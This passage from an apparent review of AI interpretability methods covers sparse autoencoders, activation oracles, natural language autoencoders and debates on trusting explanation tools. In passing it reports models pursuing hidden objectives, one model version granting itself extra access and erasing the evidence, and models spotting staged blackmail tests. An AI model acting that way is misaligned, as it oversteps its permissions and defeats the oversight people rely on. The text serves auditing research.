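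The probe didn't explain the failure either, and it lost much of its corrective effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions. A probe also needs labelled examples of what the auditor is looking for. The teams in the hidden-objective game had none, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them. The negative results are therefore mainly evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known problem, and weaker evidence against using them to look for an unknown one.

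### What interventions prove

The strongest evidence for replacement networks comes from experiments on the original model. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for the Dallas prompt, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". To test this, the team suppressed the Texas units' contribution inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and added the contribution of California units, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". A badly wrong account would probably not have predicted that answer.

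They also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the team suppressed these units and activated one for "green", the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, which nobody could have established from the finished poem. The team found units for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

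Birardi and Paulo ran a larger test on simple facts, making 45,596 swaps in Gemma 2 2B like the one from Texas to California. Their labelled groups of units had the predicted effect in all four subject areas they tested.

A successful intervention shows that changing a set of directions changes the output as predicted, but the model may still have other routes to the same answer. The Dallas graph, for example, includes a shortcut from "Dallas" straight to "Austin" alongside the route through Texas.

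The tests are also coarser than the graphs, because Ameisen's team usually changes whole groups of units at once, often by reversing their normal activity, and chooses the range of layers where the effect is largest. For pairs of single units, the strength of the link in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When the team disturbed an activation, the graph's underlying network predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers. Some of the agreement between the graphs and the tests is automatic, because the procedure holds activations at their predicted values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey's team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's final output.

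Korznikov's partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a standard test of targeted edits to a model, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. People can therefore steer a model successfully with units that training barely shaped, so successful steering is weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

Interventions are most convincing when they test a narrow claim, such as that the model works out the state before it names the capital. They are much less useful for showing that a graph is complete. Suppose an auditor confirms that a lending model's "low income" units lead it to refuse an applicant. The model might also have inferred her sex from her occupation and counted it against her. If the dictionary has no unit for sex, the influence of that inference would be in the error nodes.

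## Language models that explain other models

A sparse autoencoder can only identify properties that have a unit in its dictionary, and someone still has to work out what each unit means. Ordinary language isn't limited to a fixed list of properties. Researchers have therefore used one language model to describe the internals of another in plain sentences, at first one unit at a time and more recently a whole activation at a time.

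### From labels to questions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label every unit in the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 worked from sample passages, as models now do when they label the units of sparse autoencoders. It then used only the label to predict how active the unit would be on each word of other text. The label's score measured how well these predictions matched the unit's real activity.

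The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. A high score could also be misleading. Suppose a unit responds to snow, and every passage about snow in the test text also mentions wolves. The label "wolves" would score well but fail on an article about skiing. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether units responded to all and only the texts that fitted their labels, and whether changing a unit affected how the model handled the labelled concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the units had little or none of the causal effect that their labels implied. Superposition is a likely reason.

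An activation oracle works on whole activations and answers questions about them. It is a copy of the model under study with further training. The auditor runs the original model on a prompt, copies out some activations and inserts them into a question for the oracle, such as which word the model is hiding. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the question and added the copied activation v to the placeholder's own activation h at an early layer, scaled to the same length:

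h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Each question was about instructions the original model had received, whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before or after the point where the activation was taken.

One test used 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. On a task with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best such tool 52%. However, Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. An auditor also has to know what to ask, and researchers at Anthropic saw scores shift by about ten points after simple rewordings of the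 question.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, which uses two language models. The verbalizer takes in an activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor then estimates the activation, as ĥ, from those paragraphs alone. Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

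The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance from the activations to h̄ is 0.50, and from the activations to their reconstructions is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0.

Both models start as copies of the target, the model under study. An unmodified copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore gave both models preliminary training, called a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it which features a language model would be using at the end of each snippet to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer, a guess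 based only on the text, from the target's activation at that point, and they trained the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. This stage brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards, but the verbalizer gets no feedback on which of its statements are true. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start, so that people can still read it. By the end of training, the reconstructions explain 0.6–0.8 of the variance in the activations.

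The two models could in principle develop a private code that only looks like English. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The verbalizer is a full copy of the target, and the reconstructor is a copy of its first l layers. For a target with N parameters spread evenly over L layers, the pair has about

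N × (1 + l/L)

parameters. The explainers for Claude read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, which makes them about 1.67 times as large as their target. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the verbalizer would have 175 billion parameters and the 64-layer reconstructor about 117 billion, or 292 billion together. The 12 sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small were larger relative to their model, at 3.7 times its size, but they covered every layer, and this pair covers only one.

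Someone who just wants to read descriptions needs only the verbalizer. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the model's state at one token takes roughly 500 times the computation of processing that token. The team considers it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A person would need about 280 hours to read the descriptions for a transcript of that length.

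### What the descriptions uncovered

An early pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The verbalizer's text referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

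The verbalizer may have been less necessary here than this account suggests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty data first in nine out of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 ranked it in the top three in six out of ten. Neither a guess nor the verbalizer's text was enough to confirm the cause, and the researchers were sure only once they had found the data.

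The reconstructor lets researchers test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente's team returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Opus 4.6. In the description at the line break, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and carrots to cheese. They then rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When this steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit". The steering worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

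The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that a second experiment avoids. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common, although the edit mentioned no particular number. The team took this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works much like a new instruction in the prompt. The behaviour was also fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

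Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes an automated version of the 2025 auditing game, in which a model secretly aims for high scores from reward models. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find this motive without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that referred to known biases of reward models.

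That is a clear improvement, though the agent still failed more than five-sixths of the time. Explainers trained on a later layer detected individual quirks, but reward models never appeared in their explanations. When the agent could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, searching worked well by itself and the explainer added nothing.

Anthropic has also used the method in real audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra access rights and then removed the evidence. The verbalizer's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

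### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in staged situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and developers check whether it will blackmail him. A good result means little if the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

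To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript and had a grading model read the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. In ordinary use of Claude by people who had agreed to share their data, the rate was below 1%. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never written that it suspected a test.

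These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 0.049). The low rate in ordinary use suggests that such mentions are rarer than that, at least on everyday text. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it indicated less awareness than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands.

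Nobody can directly check what the model "believed", so the team tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they steered away. It also tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic, for instance by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Šekrst and Geld object that a model that registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting, with no belief about being tested, would give the same results. The objection is sound, but a developer has reason to worry either way, because a model that responds to exam-like wording may also behave differently once the wording is ordinary.

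### How many of the claims are true

Fraser-Taliente's team used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims about the input text and check each against that text. Claims about the theme were true 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about details 24%. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the passage.

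The explainers that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four of them and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of their claims. For a text that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an explainer correctly wrote that a real name was coming, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since a separate model given only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

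More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose.

An experiment from August 2026 showed how untrue explanations can be while still allowing good reconstruction. The researchers trained two explainers for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that differed only in their warm start. For one, Claude described the text snippets as usual. For the other, it made up false statements about them, such as that a Latin American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each explainer's claims were plausible, given the text.

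| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The explainer that started from false statements ended up almost as good at reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, even when it invented everything else. That word carries a lot of information about the activation. An explainer trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67.

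Reinforcement learning did remove some of what the warm start had put in. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 rounds, presumably because it was the same for every activation and took up limited space.

The study covered one small, fairly old model and used 20,000 documents, compared with Anthropic's 100,000. Even its normal explainer made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. But one example is enough to show that two explainers can reconstruct about equally well even when one makes ten times as many plausible claims as the other.

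### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

A description can identify an activation well enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it, even if part of the description is false. Suppose a verbalizer reads an activation from a lending assistant and produces the description "Loan application with two late payments; the model is estimating whether the applicant can repay." Suppose the second half is then changed to "the model is guessing the applicant's sex". If the first half already identifies the activation, both versions could score almost the same, even though the second half is the part an auditor cares about. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that training rewards a phrase for moving the reconstruction closer to the target, whether or not the phrase is true.

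*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the idea with a released reconstructor, which turned competing descriptions into activations to see which came closer to the real one. The verbalizer's own description came closer than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It came closer than copies of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is too close to 50% to rule out chance. The changed claims were all about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. The test didn't cover claims about the model's reasoning.

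Conversely, a true and useful statement can earn no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which point right, left, up and down, each with length 1. If the reconstructor has no information and guesses "right", its squared error is 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. If the text rules out half the possibilities by stating that the direction is horizontal, the error is 0 or 4, and the average is still 2.

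An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" is now enough to show that the original points right. Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly, but on three open models it kept most of the gain in usefulness, and false claims increased less during training.

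### Checking a description

Fraser-Taliente's team advises reading the descriptions for their themes and treating them as a source of hypotheses. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby tokens, since recurring claims about the text were true more often. This check takes little effort, but it is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. The same verbalizer writes all the descriptions, so it could repeat a mistake at every token.

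Independent methods are a better way to check the descriptions. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct sum was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. Interventions such as the edited rhyme are another option. Anyone can also check claims about the input by reading it. Šekrst and Geld point out that these checks are hardest where auditors most need them, such as when they look for a hidden objective in a released model and nobody has planted the answer in advance.

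Karvonen, Ong and their co-authors tested whether descriptions help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the output range of a function in a short program as 2 to 9, when it was really 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. Opus did no better with natural language autoencoders, activation oracles or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

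The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But they said that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where a change did alter the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why the tools do better in auditing games. A planted secret stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the prompt, but the cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, among many other things that the description also mentions.

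Working with the small open model Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing have since tried to make the explainers more accurate by adding a reward for claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged true. Using the reward in a short final stage of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the verbalizer produced vaguer text, which is harder to get wrong. They also found that longer training improved reconstruction but made the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks, such as revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

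None of their changes helped much with the task of telling from a description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor who suspects a hint in the prompt can check by deleting it and running the model again.

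## The argument that an explanation tool adds a second layer of opacity

Auditors usually turn to an explanation tool when they have run out of simple tests, such as deleting a suspected hint. At that point they are also least able to notice the tool's mistakes. Critics have turned this worry into a general argument against using other models to explain opaque ones.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) makes this argument about medicine. Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm, A, to diagnose skin cancer from pictures of moles, and adds a program, P, to explain A's diagnoses by the mole's size, shape and colour. The doctor sees an appealing heat map or decision tree and believes it shows how A works. But P may have ignored a factor that affected A's diagnosis, and she has no way of knowing. Durán and Jongsma conclude that P has only moved the problem, because the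 doctor now needs a reason to trust P.

Written out in steps, the argument has three premises:

1. An explanation tool is a further model, with assumptions of its own.
2. The person who uses the tool cannot follow how it works.
3. She cannot check whether its explanations are faithful unless she already understands the original model or uses yet another tool.

If all three are true, she faces two opaque objects instead of one, and a tool for checking the tool would make three.

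### More work, unknown error and false confidence

The conclusion could refer to three kinds of harm. The first is extra work. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an engineer whose model fails has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. The second is unknown error, when the user can't tell how often the explanations are wrong. The third is false confidence, when an explanation makes the user trust the model more than the evidence justifies.

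These harms can occur separately. Exact SHAP scores for a small model take extra work to understand but contain no calculation error. False confidence doesn't require a second model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) mentions a 2019 experiment with "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no information about the recommendation. People reported about as much trust after reading these as after reading real explanations.

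Rudin gives an example from image recognition. A heat map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as the map of the evidence that it showed a transverse flute. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, and a reader who sees just that one will probably think it explains the model's answer.

Explanations don't always create false confidence. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations sometimes made people more inclined to follow a system uncritically. In a 2024 study they also cite, radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions in X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the relevant areas than when it gave only its prediction. With the highlighting, they followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Whether an explanation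 creates false confidence therefore depends on the task and the reader as well as on how opaque the tool is.

### Whether the tool is opaque too

Every explanation tool makes assumptions, such as what counts as a missing input, but not every tool is an additional model. A plain gradient is computed directly from the original model's weights. Replacement networks and natural language autoencoders are additional models, and some are larger than the model they explain.

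Explanation tools also differ in how hard they are to follow. A person can work out by hand LIME's scores for a loan decision with two inputs, but nobody can follow how a language model turns an activation into a paragraph. Opacity also depends on the person, so a data scientist may understand a LIME fit that means nothing to the applicant who was refused the loan.

If P in the hospital example is a small decision tree, the doctor can follow every question in it but still not know whether A's diagnoses depend on the same things. How well a tool matches the model therefore matters more than how opaque the tool is, since a completely readable tool can mislead her and an opaque one can be right.

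Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, makes a similar point about science. She argues that what mainly limits how much people can learn from an opaque model is a lack of evidence connecting it to the thing it models, which she calls link uncertainty. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One classifies pictures of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
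- Another, called deep patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It seems to rely partly on proxies, such as an earlier doctor's decision to order a test.
- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. But it relies partly on grooming and on how people pose for such pictures, so its success is poor evidence for its developers' theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation.

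The same reasoning applies to an explanation tool, except that the thing to be understood is the original model. Evidence for the link is easier to get here, because researchers can test what a tool suggests about a model by changing the model's input or activations and running it again, as Anthropic's researchers did when they replaced Texas with California. Testing what deep patient suggests about a disease may require clinical trials or studies that run for years.

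Sullivan's argument has a weakness, however. She accepts that people learn little from a model if they know nothing about how it works, and she counts saliency maps as a good enough source of that knowledge. But some popular maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. Her defence of opaque models therefore depends partly on explanation tools whose own link to the model needs evidence. Sullivan has since argued, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that a model needs more outside evidence and must be more transparent when a mistake could do more harm.

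### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues that explanations of opaque models must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, it would equal the original, and people could use it instead. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, which she thinks is enough to make both models untrustworthy.

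She is right about complete explanations. Anyone who has the short formula for the clock-face network can discard its 47,616 weights. But most explanations cover only a small part of what a model does, and a partial explanation can be exactly true. For example, the statement "With one late payment instead of two, the model would have approved this loan" may be entirely correct even though it could not replace the model.

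The two models may also agree for different reasons, which may be a worse problem than the 10% of cases in which they disagree. A user can detect a disagreement by running both models on the case in front of her, but she can't tell from matching outputs whether the reasons match too. Rudin considers the assumption that they do the more important misconception about explanations. Her example is an analysis of COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a weighted sum to the software's scores and found that race mattered even after taking age and criminal history into account. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be a weighted sum, so it may not depend on race except through age and criminal history.

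A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a risk score of 8 to everyone under 25 and 2 to everyone else. An analyst explains it with a weighted sum of age and group membership, fitted to four people:

| Group | Age | Model's score | Score from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| A | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 2 |

The best fit is 11 − 0.3 × age, plus 3 for members of group A. It reproduces every score exactly, but it implies that people in group A score three points higher than people of the same age in group B, even though the model never uses the group. Testing one invented 30-year-old in group A would reveal the mistake, because the model gives 2 and the explanation gives 5. Outsiders can't freely run such tests on COMPAS because it is proprietary.

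Some philosophers reply to Rudin that an explanation can be useful even if it is partly false, because scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law assumes that gas molecules never attract each other, but it still helps students understand why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day. LIME similarly sets the effect of minor inputs to zero so that the reader notices the major ones, and it concentrates on small changes because an applicant is more likely to be able to make them. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, accept that a substitute model works differently from the original and can be highly unreliable, but argue that people can still learn from it if they investigate it as they would any scientific model.

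This is a good answer to the demand for perfect fidelity. But physicists also know when the gas law fails, and they have a more accurate equation for those cases. Users of explanation tools rarely know the limits of the approximations they are given. A LIME user can see that the fit gave 0.87 instead of 0.9 for the applicant she is looking at, but until somebody tests it, she doesn't know how quickly the error grows for applicants who differ from this one.

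### A race against complexity

Approximations may also get worse as models grow. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, describes an explanation as a compressed account of what a model did. Too much detail overwhelms readers, so explanations can't keep growing with models, and Sarkar infers that they must lose more detail as models get larger. A one-page explanation of Kimi K3 would condense about 22,600 times as many parameters as a one-page explanation of GPT-2 small.

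That is true of a complete account of how a prediction was made, but much of the lost detail may not matter to the reader's question. The clock-face formula, for example, is just as short for a larger network. Sarkar himself observes that people explain their behaviour well enough without describing their brains. An employee can explain why she was late by saying that her bus was cancelled.

When a model gets bigger, a one-page explanation of it is still one page, but the tool leaves out more and the reader depends more on what it selects. She is therefore more likely to be harmed by errors she can't see than by extra work.

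Sarkar thinks explanations may never catch up with models, but he considers this less of a problem than it seems. People mostly use technology for low-stakes tasks, and they rarely want explanations for film recommendations or search suggestions. Explanations also require computation, which cloud companies charge for, so some users may not be able to afford them. Still, Sarkar notes that the same large model may do both trivial and serious work. Even if a bank doesn't need explanations when a model drafts emails, it may need them when the same model refuses loans.

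### Finding an explanation and checking it

Checking an explanation can be far easier than finding it, just as a sudoku is easier to check than to solve. Suppose a lender's model has 30 yes-or-no inputs, and a refused applicant wants to know the smallest change that would have got her the loan. A program may have to try a huge number of combinations to find it. But if a tool answers "no bankruptcy and a guarantor", she or an auditor can run the model once with those two changes and see whether it approves. It doesn't matter whether the tool is a formula, a network with a trillion parameters or a lucky guess. (One run can't establish that no smaller change would do.)

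Other explanations are harder to check. A tool might report that the bankruptcy and the missing guarantor were enough for a refusal, whatever the other 28 answers were. With logistic regression, an auditor can check this in one run by setting each of the 28 answers to the value that helps the applicant most. If the model still refuses, the claim is true. In a neural network, whether one answer helps can depend on the others, so in the worst case she has to try all 2²⁸ combinations, about 268 million. With 300 inputs, there would be more than 10⁸⁹ combinations. She needs only one combination that the model approves to disprove the claim, but it may be hard to find.

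In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proved how hard such questions are for different types of model:

| Question | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Are these inputs enough to settle the decision? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

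"Easy" means the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed counterexample. The remaining entry is harder still, because the program has to search for a set of inputs and rule out every counterexample to each candidate. These results describe worst cases, so a particular network may be much easier. Even a readable model can be hard to summarise, since the decision tree has one hard entry in the table.

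Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied the same kind of problem for the circuits inside a network. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on a given input is hard in general, and approximate versions of many such problems are hard too. Checking a proposed circuit on that input takes a single run with the rest of the network switched off, but checking it on all possible inputs again means ruling out every counterexample.

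They also identified more modest goals that are easy to reach. Suppose researchers switch off a network's 1,000 components one after another in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component breaks the circuit. They can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten runs. The resulting circuit may be far from the smallest, but they know at least one component it needs to work.

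A user can check an explanation without understanding the model if the explanation predicts what the model will do on a particular input. Often she only needs to run the model once. The claim that checking requires understanding the model is more plausible for explanations that cover all inputs, and for descriptions of a model's reasoning that make no testable prediction.

### Trusting an instrument by its record

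Doctors rely on MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can trust an opaque algorithm on similar grounds. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers can show this by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, testing whether the results hold when its assumptions change, looking at how earlier versions and similar systems performed, and asking experts to judge it. Given such evidence, a doctor could trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, even without knowing how it works inside.

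This remedy weakens their objection to explanation tools. If a good record can justify trust in A, it can also justify trust in P, however opaque P is. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they suggest including transparency among the things that make an algorithm trustworthy.

An explanation tool's track record is harder to establish, though. Doctors may see the effects in their patients when a program gets a chemotherapy dose wrong, but if an explanation tool gives a refused applicant the wrong reason, later events may not reveal the error.

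Researchers can create a record with ground-truth tests. They take a model whose workings or flaws they already know, often because they planted them, and compare the tool's explanation with the right answer. This stops the regress because they don't need a second tool or have to understand how the first one works. Ribeiro's team tested LIME this way on models that used at most ten words, and the auditing games with planted objectives work the same way.

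Doboszewski and Elder set a similar condition for opaque methods in astronomy. They say astronomers should first test a method in areas already explored by other means. Outside those areas, astronomers should trust its results only if independent methods agree.

### Where a good record may not carry over

An example from cosmology shows why Doboszewski and Elder are cautious. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes, and it learned to estimate the density of matter in a universe from a single galaxy, to within about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from the IllustrisTNG simulations failed on galaxies from the SIMBA simulations, and vice versa. Because the network is opaque, nobody could easily tell what it had learned that was specific to one set of simulations. Medical systems can have the same problem. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that supports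 decisions about cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

An explanation tool that has found 80% of planted flaws may find a much smaller share of the flaws that arise by accident. In AuditBench, the method of planting a behaviour affected how hard it was to find, and accidental flaws are not planted at all. They may also stand out less than planted ones.

False alarms are even harder to measure, because the researchers need a model known to have no flaws, and nobody can certify that about a large language model. They can train a copy without the planted flaw and count how often the tool reports that flaw anyway, but this count doesn't include false alarms about other flaws.

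Developers can respond by limiting what a tool reports. Doboszewski and Elder discuss PRIMO, which uses simulations to produce a black hole image sharper than the telescopes can resolve. They advise against relying on the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it. PRIMO's developers also published a version of the image blurred to the telescopes' resolution. The developer of an explanation tool could likewise report only the kinds of claims that have passed ground-truth tests, or at least label the rest as guesses.

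### What a warning is worth

Suppose one model in 20 has a hidden flaw, and a tool catches 80% of flaws. Among 1,000 models, 50 have a flaw and the tool flags 40 of them. If it also flags 10% of the 950 sound models, it raises 95 false alarms, and only 40 of its 135 warnings (30%) are right. If it flags 1% of the sound models, it raises about 10 false alarms, and 81% of its warnings are right.

| False alarm rate | Correct warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is right | Chance of a flaw if there is no warning |
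|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 40 | 9.5 | 81% | 1.1% |

The warning looks the same in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know the tool's error rate can't tell which row applies. If there is no warning, the chance of a flaw depends heavily on the catch rate and hardly at all on the false alarm rate. A tool that caught only 20% of flaws would leave a 4.5% chance of a flaw in each model it passed, compared with 5% before the test.

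The condition for an opaque tool to be informative is simple. Let p be the share of models with a flaw, s the share of flawed models that the tool flags, and f the share of sound models that it flags. After a warning, the probability of a flaw is

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

This is higher than p if s is greater than s·p + f·(1 − p). Subtracting s·p from both sides leaves s·(1 − p) > f·(1 − p), so the condition is

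s > f

A warning is evidence of a flaw whenever the tool flags flawed models more often than sound ones, regardless of how the tool works. Even if a user knows only that the false alarm rate is between 1% and 10%, a warning raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to between 30% and 81%.

Whether that is enough to act on depends on the action. A warning multiplies the odds of a flaw by s/f, and the odds start at 1 to 19. A developer who will withdraw a model only if it is more likely than not to have a flaw therefore needs a tool with s/f above 19. The ratio is 8 for the tool with 10% false alarms and 80 for the one with 1%, so only a warning from the second tool would lead her to withdraw the model. If she instead orders a closer inspection whenever the probability reaches 10%, a ratio of about 2.1 is enough, and both tools are useful.

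A tool's record doesn't determine where to set such thresholds. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Given the same prediction, some doctors would start antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

Showing that a tool has a low false alarm rate takes many tests. By the rule of three, if a tool raises no alarm on 30 sound models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 sound models without an alarm.

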